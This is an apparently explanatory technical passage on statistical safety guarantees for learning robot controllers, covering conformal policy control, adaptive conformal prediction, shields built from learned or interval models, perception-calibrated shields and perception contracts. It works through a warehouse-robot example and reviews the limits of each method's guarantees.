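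A change of policy is a special case, because the engineers know exactly how likely each policy is to choose each action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one that is known to be safe. Suppose that with a person nearby the old policy creeps 10 per cent of the time and otherwise waits, and a newly trained policy creeps 80 per cent of the time. One creep in 100 leads to a near miss, and the operator accepts near misses on 0.6 per cent of decisions. The method caps the ratio of new to old probabilities and rescales the result:

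- With a cap of 2, the probability of creeping is at most 20 per cent before rescaling. Waiting also has 20 per cent, so the robot creeps half the time and has near misses on 0.5 per cent of decisions.
- With a cap of 3, it creeps 60 per cent of the time and just meets the limit.
- With a cap of 4, the near-miss rate is 0.67 per cent, which is too high.

The engineers do not know the near-miss rate, so the program estimates it from the old policy's weighted records, plus one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome. The program starts from the smallest cap, which reproduces the old policy, and raises the cap until the estimate exceeds the limit. Choosing the best-looking policy first and estimating its risk afterwards would favour policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

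The guarantee bounds expected risk, averaged over draws of the calibration data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a limit α of at most one half, the expected loss is at most α + (1 − α) · s, where s measures the relative change in the chosen cap when the program leaves out one record rather than another. With α = 1 per cent and s = 0.01, the bound is almost 2 per cent. Prinster and colleagues state that the guarantee is less informative about individual decisions and depends on a stable distribution of contexts, the situations in which the policy acts.

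That last condition is a problem for a robot in an aisle, because each action affects the situation it meets next. Treating the whole trip as one action avoids this, but the ratios then multiply, so a trip of 20 creeps under the new policy has a weight of 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The paper's experiments involve regression data, medical answers and strings of symbols that imitate biological sequences. In the sequence experiment, more than 80 per cent of an unrestricted model's outputs eventually violated the constraint. Moderate limits on the risk improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

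Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, name two limitations of the earlier method. Its theorem requires exact weights, which take a sum over all possible orderings of the data, but in practice the program uses an approximation that the theorem does not cover. Also, a low average risk does not guarantee a low risk for the policy that the engineers deploy. Their method estimates the risk of each policy in a finite list of candidates. It then simulates how far the estimates might fall below the true risks, takes the largest shortfall across all candidates, and adds a high quantile of it to every estimate. Only candidates whose corrected estimates meet the limit are eligible, and if there are none, the robot keeps its safe policy. Because the correction covers all the candidates at once, the engineers may choose any eligible candidate.

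The theorem bounds the probability of deploying a policy that is too risky, but only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. In one experiment, on cancer diagnosis, the program starts with 50 records and adds 20 per round. The method kept to its limits there, but the theorem does not cover so few records. The proof also requires every candidate policy to give every action some minimum probability in every situation. For the warehouse robot, this would include driving at full speed towards a person, unless a shield first removes that action from the list.

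| Repair | What it guarantees | What the engineers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Adding η | A failure rate of at most ε + η, with the original confidence | A limit on the size of the shift |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Coverage on average over calibration sets and new cases | How much more or less likely each case has become |
| Robust updates in rounds | For each round, a safe policy with confidence 1 − δ | Limits on people's reactions, and a safe starting margin |
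| Conformal policy control | Expected risk of at most α plus a stability term | A safe policy, and every policy's action probabilities |
| High-probability version | In the limit of many rounds, at most a δ chance of a policy that is too risky | The same, with a minimum probability for every action |

### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction needs none of the knowledge in the right-hand column, but it gives a different kind of guarantee. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, apply it to a planner that predicts other agents' paths. The program replaces the fixed miss rate α with a level α_t that changes after every step:

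α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − e_t).

Here e_t is 1 if the last prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the level and so widens the margin, while each success narrows it slightly. With α = 1 per cent and γ = 0.005, it takes 99 successes to undo one miss.

The long-run average follows from the arithmetic, whatever the people do. When the level falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite, so no further miss can occur and the level rises again. It can therefore never fall below −γ. Each miss uses up some of the level, so the number of misses cannot run far ahead of the number that α allows. Over T steps, the average miss rate exceeds α by at most

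(α₀ + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₀ is the starting level. If engineers want a bound on the difference in both directions, they replace α₀ with the larger of α₀ and 1 − α₀. For α₀ = 1 per cent and γ = 0.005, this two-sided bound is 9.95 over 20 steps, which says nothing about a rate between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 steps it is about 0.02.

The safety side is tighter, at 0.15 over 20 steps, but an average miss rate of up to 16 per cent allows three misses in a trip. If these happen at the first three decisions, the level falls from 0.01 to about 0.005, then to 0.0001, then below zero. The margin is then infinite for the next 97 decisions.

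With a long-run average error of 1 per cent, the risk on a single step can still be much higher. A program could meet the target by predicting that the person may be anywhere on 99 steps and nowhere on the hundredth, when anyone in the aisle would be outside the predicted region. Adaptive prediction doesn't behave this crudely, but its guarantee alone doesn't rule out such behaviour. Wang, Feng and colleagues point out that the method adjusts only after errors have occurred, so it responds late when people suddenly change how they move.

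A target for whole trips is even harder to meet. To keep the miss rate for 20-decision trips to 1 per cent, the robot needs a level of 0.05 per cent per decision. With the same step size, a single miss pushes the level so far below zero that the margin stays infinite for about 1,800 decisions, or 90 trips.

Infinite margins also conflict with the planner's theorem, which assumes that the optimisation problem has a solution at every step. Dixit and colleagues replace infinity with the largest physically possible error and keep the level between 0 and 1. Keeping the level in that range lets the margin shrink sooner after a run of misses, but the proof of the long-run average relies on the level going below zero. They tested the planner in simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each of two target rates, 2.5 and 5 per cent. It found a solution in 83.8 and 80.9 per cent of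 runs respectively. In those runs, it avoided the frisbee 99.2 and 100 per cent of the time, and passed much closer to it than the more cautious planners in the comparison. The theorem does not apply to the remaining runs, for which they suggest backup controllers.

The update also lowers the level by the same amount for every miss, whether a person is one centimetre outside the margin or is hit by the robot. Wu, Ong and colleagues call this severity-blindness in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), and their method gives more weight to a miss that leads to a violation. If a collision counts five times as much as an ordinary miss, it lowers the level by 0.025 instead of 0.005. The method bounds both the frequency and the total cost of violations, again as long-run averages, and in their experiments both were lower than with the standard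 rule. The extra widening still comes only after a violation.

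## Shields built on models learned from data

A shield's proof applies to the real robot only if the probabilities in the model are right. In the dusty aisle, where brakes fail 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, the shield let the robot creep past people when the robot should have waited. Engineers can measure the probabilities instead of assuming them, then carry out the proof for every model that is plausible given the measurements. This produces a combined certificate, a safety argument that depends on both a proof and a statistical bound.

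### From samples to a set of models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the engineers have a simulator but do not know its transition probabilities. Their method has four steps:

1. For every state and every action, run the action N times from that state and count how often each next state follows.
2. Put a Clopper-Pearson interval around the probability of each transition, meaning each combination of state, action and next state.
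3. Divide the permitted error β equally among the transitions. By the union bound, all the intervals are then correct together with confidence at least 1 − β.
4. Compute a shield that is safe for every model whose probabilities lie within the intervals.

Suppose the robot's model has 100 states and 4 actions, with swerving as the fourth. If any state might follow any other, there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 transitions. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, the 5 per cent chance of error is split evenly among their intervals, so each may be wrong with probability 0.05/40,000, or 1.25 in a million.

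The intervals turn the model into an interval MDP, in which each transition probability may lie anywhere in a given range. (A robust MDP is the general form, which also allows sets of probabilities with other shapes.) Step 4 uses the same backward calculation as for a known model, except that for each action, the program chooses the probabilities that make a collision most likely while staying within their ranges and adding up to 1.

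For example, the engineers might sample 1,000 creeps and 1,000 emergency stops, and find that the person steps forward 10 times and the brakes fail 50 times. With an error probability of 1.25 in a million, the upper limits are 3.5 per cent for a step forward and 9.1 per cent for a brake failure. The worst-case risk of a creep is their product, 0.32 per cent, about six times the true 0.05 per cent.

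### A budget for the whole trip

The shield does not compare this risk with a fixed threshold. It keeps track of the violation budget, the risk still allowed, which starts at the operator's limit of 1 per cent. With each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every possible next state under two rules:

- No state receives less than its minimum, which is the collision risk from there if the robot acts as safely as possible and the probabilities are the worst in the set.
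- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, is no larger than the current budget.

The program that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested does this simply, by raising the minimum of every next state by the same amount, as far as the second rule allows. If the robot creeps, the state with a person in its path needs a budget of at least 9.1 per cent. The state in which the person stays put needs none, because the robot can wait there at no risk. Covering these minimums takes 0.32 per cent from the budget on average, so if the person stays put, the robot continues with 0.68 per cent. A second creep leaves 0.37 per cent and a third 0.05 per cent. The shield blocks a fourth, and the robot has to wait for the person to leave.

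With 20,000 samples of each kind and the same observed rates, each creep counts as a 0.08 per cent risk, so the robot can creep 12 times in a trip. With the exact probabilities, it could creep at all 20 decisions.

Since every state receives at least its minimum, the agent always has a permitted action, whatever happened before. This removes the stuck states that weaken fixed-threshold shields. The construction's one precondition is that the starting state's minimum is within the operator's limit. If the intervals are too wide for that, no shield exists until the engineers collect more data.

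### The guarantee and its confidence

In their soundness theorem, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the learned set contains every true probability, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the probability of a violation within the limit in the true system. The set contains them all with confidence at least 1 − β, so the safety guarantee also holds with at least that confidence.

This confidence covers all permitted policies at once, so the engineers can retrain the robot 20 times behind the shield without using up any more of the 5 per cent error. But if the simulator happens to produce too few brake failures in the sample, the shield may permit too much risk for any robot trained behind it.

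The researchers also prove that, if the program computes the minimums exactly, an agent using the shield can earn as much reward as any policy that is safe for the whole learned set. When the abstraction loses no detail that matters, the width of the intervals therefore determines how restrictive the shield is.

### How much data the proof needs

Suppose that 1,000 samples of some state-action pair never led to a collision. The program's inputs don't rule out a collision there, so the upper limit on its probability is 1 − (1.25 × 10⁻⁶ / 2)^(1/1,000), or about 1.4 per cent. (Dividing by 2 assigns half of the error to each end of the interval.) If this limit applied to all 20 decisions of a trip, the worst-case collision probability would be 25 per cent.

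To bring that figure down to 1 per cent, the limit for each decision must be about 0.05 per cent. This takes roughly 28,400 collision-free samples per pair, or 11.4 million for all 400 pairs. At 200 trips and 4,000 decisions a day, the robot would need about eight years to collect them in the warehouse, even if it visited every pair equally often. Testing one frozen policy takes only 299 trips, but the proof covers every policy the shield permits, out of about 10⁶⁰ that fix one action per state in a model with 100 states and 4 actions.

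The table shows how the requirement depends on the way the engineers bound the risk.

| Method | Collision-free samples per pair for a 1 per cent trip bound |
|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, whole 5 per cent error on one interval | 7,300 |
| Clopper-Pearson, error divided among 2,000 transitions | 22,500 |
| Clopper-Pearson, error divided among 40,000 transitions | 28,400 |
| Hoeffding, error divided among 40,000 transitions | 28.3 million |

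Dividing the error among 40,000 intervals multiplies the number of samples required by less than four, because that number depends only on the logarithm of the number of transitions. Knowing which transitions are possible might reduce the intervals to 2,000, which would take about a fifth fewer samples. The choice of interval matters far more, since using Hoeffding's inequality would take a thousand times as many samples here.

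Engineers can also divide the error unequally, giving little or none to the state-action pairs that Meggendorfer and colleagues identify as irrelevant to the answer. For the robot, these might include all pairs in which nobody is near the aisle. Leaving them out narrows the other intervals slightly, but most of the saving comes from not sampling them. If only 40 of the 400 pairs matter, the total falls from 11.4 million samples to about 1 million. Meggendorfer and colleagues also proved that the intervals earlier researchers had derived from the scenario approach are a weaker version of Clopper-Pearson.

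Assuming a minimum transition probability can also reduce the number of samples required. With a minimum of 1 per cent, about 1,420 samples that all lead to the same next state rule out a collision. With a minimum of 0.05 per cent, about 28,600 such samples are needed, no fewer than before.

### Shields from point estimates

A simpler alternative is to skip the intervals and treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose the engineers record ten emergency stops with brakes that fail 5 per cent of the time. There is a 60 per cent chance that they see no failures, and the estimated risk of creeping is then zero.

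Sampling errors in the estimated risks do not cancel out, because a shield permits the actions that look safe. If 100 state-action pairs each carry a 1 per cent risk, and the engineers sample each one 100 times, about 37 will show no failure. A shield that requires an estimated risk below 0.5 per cent will permit only those pairs, although each has a true risk of 1 per cent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two approaches in three simulated environments, each in two variants:

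- In the media-streaming task, the agent keeps a data buffer filled but may use the fast connection only a limited number of times. The second variant limits a randomly changing danger level instead.
- In a grid of 225 cells, the agent has to avoid bombs while moving between coloured goals. The second variant allows it to touch a bomb if it then reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for another step.
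- In Pac-Man, the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost. In the second variant, its moves sometimes go wrong.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95 per cent. At small to moderate sample sizes, the shields built from point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level. The shields built from intervals met that level wherever the program could build them. They earned less with few samples, but came close to a shield built from the true probabilities as the samples increased. In the second Pac-Man variant, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield existed.

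Most of the required safety levels were loose. Four of the six tasks allowed a violation in half of all episodes, ordinary Pac-Man allowed 5 per cent, and only the medic task required 99 per cent safety. The researchers measured safety over just 15 evaluation episodes for each configuration, averaging the results over three training runs. Fifteen episodes without a violation show only that the failure rate is below about 18 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A policy that failed in 10 per cent of episodes would get through all 15 without a violation about 21 per cent of the time. These tests can therefore expose a bad shield, as they did for the shields built on point estimates, but the case for the interval shields depends on the theorem.

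### What the samples do not supply

The method estimates probabilities, but the engineers have to supply the rest of the model.

A shield built on a learned model needs states that record everything that affects the next state. Otherwise, the transition probabilities are not fixed numbers. For example, if the brakes fail more often on a wet floor but the state does not record whether the floor is wet, the engineers may collect all 20,000 emergency stops on a dry day. The interval for the failure probability will then be narrow, but it will be wrong when the floor is wet.

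These methods also need a simulator that can start in any state. Sampling every state-action pair includes driving at full speed towards a person thousands of times, which cannot be done safely in a real warehouse. The guarantee then holds for the simulator, whose brakes may be better than the real ones. Real measurements can replace simulated ones for less dangerous parts of the model, such as emergency stops in front of a dummy.

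The next requirement is either the transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each action, or a minimum transition probability. In a warehouse, the graph is easier to justify for the robot's own motion than for people, who may run two cells in one step.

Finally, the probabilities must not change. Suppose the engineers record 20,000 emergency stops with a 5 per cent failure rate, and then the brakes wear until they fail 20 per cent of the time. If the engineers add another 1,000 stops to the same record, the observed rate rises only to 5.7 per cent and the upper limit to about 6.5 per cent. The old data keep the interval narrow, even though it no longer contains the current failure rate.

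### Learning the model while the agent works

In the method of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent learns in the environment itself and always begins from the initial state, so no simulator that can start from any state is needed. A program estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's experience and computes a new shield from the updated estimates every 1,000 episodes. The method assumes that the transition graph is known.

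Without a simulator, the intervals are at first so wide that almost every action looks dangerous, and an agent that avoids an action never collects the data that would show it to be safe. The method therefore lets the agent ignore the shield at 5 per cent of its decisions and pick from all actions at random. The robot would do this at least once on 64 per cent of 20-decision trips, so the shield's guarantee does not cover the learning phase.

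They also tried an optimistic shield, which judges each action by the most favourable probabilities in the set. If an action's collision risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the pessimistic shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it. The optimistic shield encourages exploration, but that interval does not show that the risk is below the limit.

Brorholt and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the model. Only the one that uses Hoeffding intervals gives a statistical guarantee from a finite amount of data, but its intervals sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find any action safe enough. The default method updates its intervals by a simple averaging rule, and the third uses point estimates.

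Even the Hoeffding version has the gap that Kueffner and colleagues found in earlier verification algorithms. It uses the full error allowance, 10 per cent in the experiments, each time the program updates the model. Over 10,000 episodes, the program updates the model from data nine times, so the union bound allows a total error probability of up to 90 per cent. The same problem arises with a simulator if engineers find that no shield exists after 1,000 samples, add more samples, and try again at the same confidence level.

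Giving each update half the error allowance of the one before keeps the total error bounded, but Kueffner and colleagues prove that the intervals then never shrink to zero if updates are evenly spaced. If a state-action pair gains 1,000 samples between updates, the upper bound on its collision probability stays above 0.07 per cent per decision, however many collision-free samples are collected. Over 20 decisions that is about 1.4 per cent, so the robot could never meet the operator's limit this way. Kueffner and colleagues instead divide the error allowance among the state-action pairs first and then run a confidence sequence for each pair, so that engineers can update the shield at any time.

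Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in five environments, with a safety threshold of 5 per cent. In one environment, which rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, the unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 3.9 per cent for the default adaptive shield and 4.5 per cent for a shield with the true probabilities. The agent's average reward was 8.3 with the adaptive shield and 19.9 with the shield that had the true probabilities.

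In an aircraft environment, the agent has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. The final policy under the default shield was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the threshold. The program seldom found a safe enough action there and mostly used its fallback rule. The pessimistic shields were not always safer than the optimistic ones, because they could keep the agent on the first tolerable route it found and prevent it from discovering a better one.

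More frequent updates did not reliably help either. The aircraft policy was unsafe 12.9 per cent of the time with a new shield every 250 episodes and 7.0 per cent of the time with one every 2,000. In the gravity environment, the corresponding figures were 0.0 and 8.2 per cent, but the agent with frequent updates received almost no reward.

### Building a shield from old records

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* covers the case where engineers have only a log of past trips and cannot run any more. The log comes from an existing policy, called the baseline. The program puts Hoeffding intervals around the transition probabilities, computes a shield against the worst case, and then looks for a better policy among the actions the shield permits. For actions that the log rarely contains, the new policy copies the baseline after the shield has removed any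 unsafe actions from it.

The theorem in this work is weaker than the one for violation budgets. It guarantees, with the stated confidence, that after each permitted action the agent can continue with a violation risk within the threshold. Like other shields without memory, this one does not limit the total risk, and three of the four benchmarks use a threshold of 20 per cent. The intervals also assume that the number of visits to each pair is fixed in advance, although it depends on the outcomes of the recorded trips. A confidence sequence would remove the need for this assumption.

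These shields need a lot of data. The Pac-Man benchmark has about 118,000 states and 4 actions, so the program divides its 10 per cent error probability among at least 472,000 transitions. A state-action pair that appears 100 times in the log gets a margin of plus or minus 28 percentage points, and reducing this to 1 point takes about 80,000 appearances. With a short log, most intervals therefore allow nearly any probability, and the calculation treats the environment almost as an opponent that can choose any move in the transition graph. Much of the protection then comes from knowing the graph and the unsafe states, and the recorded frequencies add little.

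The shield still improved the results where data were scarce. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared the average reward across all runs and across the worst ten. In Pac-Man, the worst ten runs with the shield had a higher average reward than the 1,000 runs without it, at every log size. In a second benchmark, an agent must cross a frozen lake with holes in it. With little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The researchers measured safety through the rewards, which are negative only for unsafe states, so they did not report a violation rate to compare with the threshold.

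In some benchmarks, the baseline policy with its unsafe actions removed performed worse as the log grew. The intervals narrowed while the threshold stayed the same, so the shield accepted actions it had previously blocked, some of them risky. With a short log, the wide intervals had added an unintended safety margin.

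## Shields that act on calibrated perception

The shields built from samples all assume that the robot's state is known. In practice, a neural network estimates the state from camera images and makes mistakes. If the network places a person beside the aisle when they are standing in it, the shield checks the wrong state and may permit an action that the proof rules out.

Another type of combined certificate leaves camera images out of the model, because including them would require the probability of every possible image in every state, which nobody can write down. Engineers model the robot's motion and prove which actions are safe in each state, then use labelled images to bound how often the network misreads the state.

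### A set of possible states

Scarbro and colleagues designed a shield of this type, called a conformal shield, for their aircraft on the taxiway. It works in three steps:

1. They compute an ordinary shield with threshold λ for an aircraft that always knows its true state. The shield looks five steps ahead, and the aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.
2. They calibrate the network on images with known states. Conformal prediction replaces the network's single best guess with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. An unclear image usually gives a larger set.
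3. During operation, the conformal shield permits an action only if the ordinary shield permits it in every state of the set.

Suppose the set for an image from the warehouse robot contains two states, an empty aisle and a person two metres ahead. With λ = 0.0005, the ordinary shield permits driving at normal speed only in the empty aisle, so the conformal shield limits the robot to waiting or creeping. Larger sets block more actions. If the aircraft's set contains one state that requires a left turn and another that requires a right turn, the shield may block every action.

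### What the conformal shield guarantees

Scarbro and colleagues aim for a local guarantee, which covers one decision at a time. With probability at least 1 − α, any action that the shield permits should have a value of at most λ in the true state. That value is the risk if the aircraft makes the safest choices afterwards and always sees its true state. The guarantee would therefore mean that a safe way forward exists, but the aircraft might not find it because it has to rely on the same fallible network at the next step.

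The paper does not prove this guarantee, because the calibration images come from a different distribution than the images the shielded aircraft encounters. The researchers collected the calibration images by placing a small simulated robot, which stood in for the aircraft, at random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded aircraft does not visit positions at random.

The difference can be large. Suppose the warehouse robot's sets miss the true state on 10 per cent of images with a person nearby and on 0.5 per cent of others. If 5 per cent of the calibration images show a person nearby, the overall miss rate is about 1 per cent. But a shielded robot spends much of its time waiting for people to pass. If 40 per cent of its images show a person nearby, the miss rate rises to 4.3 per cent.

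Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded aircraft in simulation, recalibrating on the images it collects, and repeating. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. Each recalibration changes the shield, which changes the images the aircraft collects. The same circular dependence arises when a robot's policy changes how people move. The researchers state that the paper's only safety theorem, which assumes perfect perception, does not apply to their experiments.

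The experiments measure the safety of the whole system. Of 5,500 images, 825 were used for calibration and another 825 for testing. The researchers counted how often each true state in the test images led to each set of states. They added these frequencies to the aircraft model as probabilities, then used a model checker to calculate how often the aircraft fails, gets stuck or completes a run of up to 30 steps. The calculation is exact, but the frequencies are estimates. At 99.5 per cent coverage, only about four of the 825 test images should have a set that omits the true state, so the model's probabilities for the most dangerous errors come from very few examples.

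Higher coverage made failures rarer, but the aircraft got stuck more often. At 95 per cent coverage, the conformal shield completed more runs than a baseline shield that acts on the network's best estimate and never gets stuck. At higher coverage, it completed fewer.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) reports results for the same shield over 200 simulated runs of 20 steps. At 99.5 per cent coverage, 12.5 per cent of the runs failed, 85.5 per cent got stuck and 2 per cent reached the end. At 95 per cent coverage, no run got stuck, but 75 per cent failed.

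### Errors accumulate over a trip

The 75 per cent figure is less surprising given the number of images. If each set contains the true state with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, all 20 sets contain it only 36 per cent of the time.

Suppose the warehouse robot has 99 per cent coverage, measured on images from its own trips. A trip of 20 images then has 0.2 wrong sets on average, so by the union bound at most 20 per cent of trips contain one or more. The share can be much lower if errors cluster. For example, if wrong sets occur only when low sun dazzles the camera, and always ten in a row, the same average means that only 2 per cent of trips are affected.

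A set that misses the true state need not lead to a collision, since the robot may choose a safe action anyway. But the proof doesn't limit the risk on such trips, so its bound must include every one of them as a collision. On the other trips, the robot takes only actions that the ordinary shield permits. If that shield limits the risk to 1 per cent per trip and always permits at least one action, these trips add at most 1 per cent. The total risk is then at most 21 per cent, of which 20 points come from perception.

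To stay within the operator's 1 per cent limit, the engineers could allow 0.5 per cent for the proof and 0.5 per cent for perception. The perception share, spread over 20 images, is 0.025 per cent per image. Conformal prediction then needs at least 3,999 calibration images, each from a different trip, before it can exclude any state. The 825 calibration images in the taxiing study support a miss rate no lower than 0.12 per cent per image, or 2.4 per cent over 20 images.

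Using a single score per trip, as in conformal planning, also works here. A 0.5 per cent miss rate requires 199 calibration trips. With the largest score as the threshold, 598 trips give 95 per cent confidence that the rate holds for the particular calibration set drawn.

The combined certificate then covers only the policy that made the trips, not every policy the shield permits. For that policy, 299 trips without a collision would certify the 1 per cent limit directly. The combined certificate is still useful if collisions during testing are unacceptable, because engineers can check the sets while a person drives the robot along the routes the policy would take.

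### Bounds that depend on the state

A few difficult images can easily dominate a single score per trip, and every other image then gets a larger set than it needs. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, start from the observation that perception errors depend more on the system's state than on time. For example, a camera image blurs at high speed, regardless of when that speed occurs.

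The method divides the states into M regions and calibrates a bound on the perception error in each. A recorded trip's score in a region is its largest perception error there, and the region's bound is the 1 − α/M quantile of these scores. By the union bound, all the regional bounds then hold throughout a new trip with probability at least 1 − α. The quantile depends on the number of regions, not the number of steps. With a 1 per cent miss rate, four regions require at least 399 calibration trips, compared with 1,999 for a separate bound at each of 20 steps.

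A program then carries out a reachability analysis. Starting from all possible initial states, it computes every command the controller could give if the perception error stays within the regional bound, then uses the equations of motion to find every state the system could reach next. It repeats this until the end of the trip. If none of the states it finds is unsafe, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

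Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a standing person. At each decision, it moves 0.2 metres if the camera's distance estimate is more than 1 metre, and otherwise stops. The camera's error is at most 0.6 metres when the person is more than 2 metres away and at most 0.1 metres when they are closer.

- With one bound of 0.6 metres for all states, the robot might still move when the person is just over 0.4 metres away, and end up 0.2 metres from them. The proof fails.
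- With a separate bound for each region, the robot can move only if the person is more than 0.9 metres away, so it always stays more than 0.7 metres from them. The proof succeeds.

Waite and colleagues search for regions that minimise the error bounds over the recorded states, giving more weight to regions that the system visits often. One version also gives more weight to early steps, because an early error widens every later set. As with the weights in conformal planning, the data used to choose the regions should be separate from the calibration data.

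In their case study, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill while a network estimates its state. The state-dependent bounds gave significantly smaller reachable sets than the time-weighted scores of Cleaveland and colleagues. The researchers later found that the approach scaled poorly because the bounds were still too loose and errors built up quickly during verification.

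Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, address both problems. They let the regions span several dimensions and divide the permitted error unequally among the regions. When a reachable set lies across a border between two regions or two driving modes, their program has to follow each possibility separately. To limit this branching, it merges branches that overlap, which makes the sets somewhat larger but keeps their number manageable. They applied the method to a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner, and again obtained much smaller sets than with time-based bounds.

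Both methods assume that the equations of motion and the controller are known exactly, and that the calibration trips use that controller. They therefore verify only that controller, not every policy behind a shield. A shield could use the same bounds during operation by treating a state as possible if its error bound allows the current reading. In the example, a reading of 1.5 metres would mean that the person could be between 1.4 and 1.6 metres away, or between 2 and 2.1.

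### Perception contracts

Engineers can also first work out how much error the proof tolerates and then test whether the network stays within that limit, rather than measuring the network's error before attempting a proof. Such a limit is called a perception contract, and it connects the part of the system that they prove safe to the part that they can only test.

In the example, a move is dangerous only if it starts less than 0.7 metres from the person, because it would then end less than 0.5 metres from them. The proof therefore assumes only that the network's reading does not exceed 1 metre when a person is closer than 0.7 metres. Other errors may make the robot stop too early, but they cannot make it come too close. A small average error is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition.

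Because the engineers fix the contract before the test, they can use the ordinary counting bounds, counting breaches instead of collisions. As usual, 299 trips without a breach bound the breach rate at 1 per cent of trips. If the engineers test single images instead, they need 5,990 independent images without a breach to get the same bound for a trip in which all 20 images show a person that close. The test images must also be representative of those the robot will take in that situation.

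This separation saves work when one part changes. If the engineers retrain the network, they repeat the test but not the proof. If they fit better brakes, they redo the proof and may find that the old network satisfies a new, looser contract. However, a contract without a statistical test of this kind is only an assumption. Scarbro and colleagues describe an earlier method by Hsieh and colleagues that replaces the camera with a simpler approximation for the proof. They note that the match between the two is checked by experiment, with no formal bound on how often the approximation fails.

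Engineers can also place the bound on the controller's actions or the resulting states instead of on the reading. A research note from the University of Florida calls this the control level and notes that the options there, such as bounding a single step or a whole trajectory, give slightly different guarantees.

### Keeping a set of beliefs

A conformal set doesn't show which of its states are more likely, and it doesn't use earlier images, which can help when the current one is unclear. If the robot saw a person ahead half a second ago, for example, the person is probably still there.

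A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, makes use of this information. It extends an MDP with a list of possible readings and, for each state, the probability of each reading. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state given all its actions and readings so far, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Scarbro and Mangal use an interval POMDP, in which the reading probabilities are known only to lie within given ranges. Their shield works as follows:

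1. The engineers collect labelled images for each state and count how often the network gives each reading. They put intervals around these probabilities in the same way as for learned transition probabilities.
2. During operation, a program tracks all the beliefs that are consistent with these intervals. The exact set soon becomes too complicated, so the program stores an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each state, which may include some impossible beliefs but never omits a possible one.
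3. The shield permits an action if, under every belief in this set, the ordinary shield would permit it with at least a chosen probability θ.

In the paper's worked example, the agent gives the first of two states a probability between 40 and 60 per cent. It then receives a reading that occurs 70 to 90 per cent of the time in the first state and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first state is now between 53.8 and 87.1 per cent. If an action is safe only in the first state and θ is 60 per cent, the shield blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 72.7 per cent and permit it.

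The reading probabilities are defined for each state, so they do not change if a new policy visits some states more or less often. This removes the main weakness of the conformal shield, provided that the states are divided finely enough. If a state covers a range of distances and a new policy keeps the robot at the difficult end of that range, the probabilities change.

### The bound and the benchmarks

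Scarbro and Mangal prove a guarantee for a whole run. If every action that the ordinary shield permits keeps the system in a safe set with probability at least γ, then with the stated confidence over the labelled data, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(θγ)^H.

The risk still accumulates with each step. In the benchmarks γ is 1, and θ = 0.95 over 20 steps guarantees safety on only 35.8 per cent of runs. To meet the warehouse operator's limit, θγ would have to be about 0.9995, so the robot would need to be at least 99.95 per cent sure that its action is safe, at every decision and under the worst belief in the set.

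In simulation, the shields failed less often than the bound allows. The table gives results from 200 runs for each shield, at the threshold with the fewest failures.

| Task | Information used by the shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing, 16 states and 16 readings | Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| | One belief from point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
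| | Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Grid with obstacles, 50 states and 3 readings | Set of beliefs | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| | One belief from point estimates | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| | Latest reading only | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The failure rates are probably somewhat too low, because Scarbro and Mangal picked each threshold by its results, but the pattern is still clear. A set of beliefs gives fewer failures than a single belief but more stuck runs, and a shield without memory avoids failure mainly by stopping almost everything. In a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, each reading nearly identifies the state, and every shield that could run completed at least 97 per cent of runs at its best threshold. In the largest task, with 344 states, tracking the set of beliefs took too much computation. In the taxiing task, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about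 9 microseconds for a single belief.

The comparison with the conformal shield used the taxiing images from the 2025 study, which are harder to read. The set-of-beliefs shield failed on 32 per cent of runs and got stuck on 46 per cent. The conformal shield, at its safest setting, failed on 12.5 per cent and got stuck on 85.5 per cent. The single-belief shield completed the most runs, 38 per cent, but failed on 47 per cent. None of these results would be acceptable on a real taxiway. A shield can respond sensibly to a poor reading, but it cannot recover information missing from the camera image.

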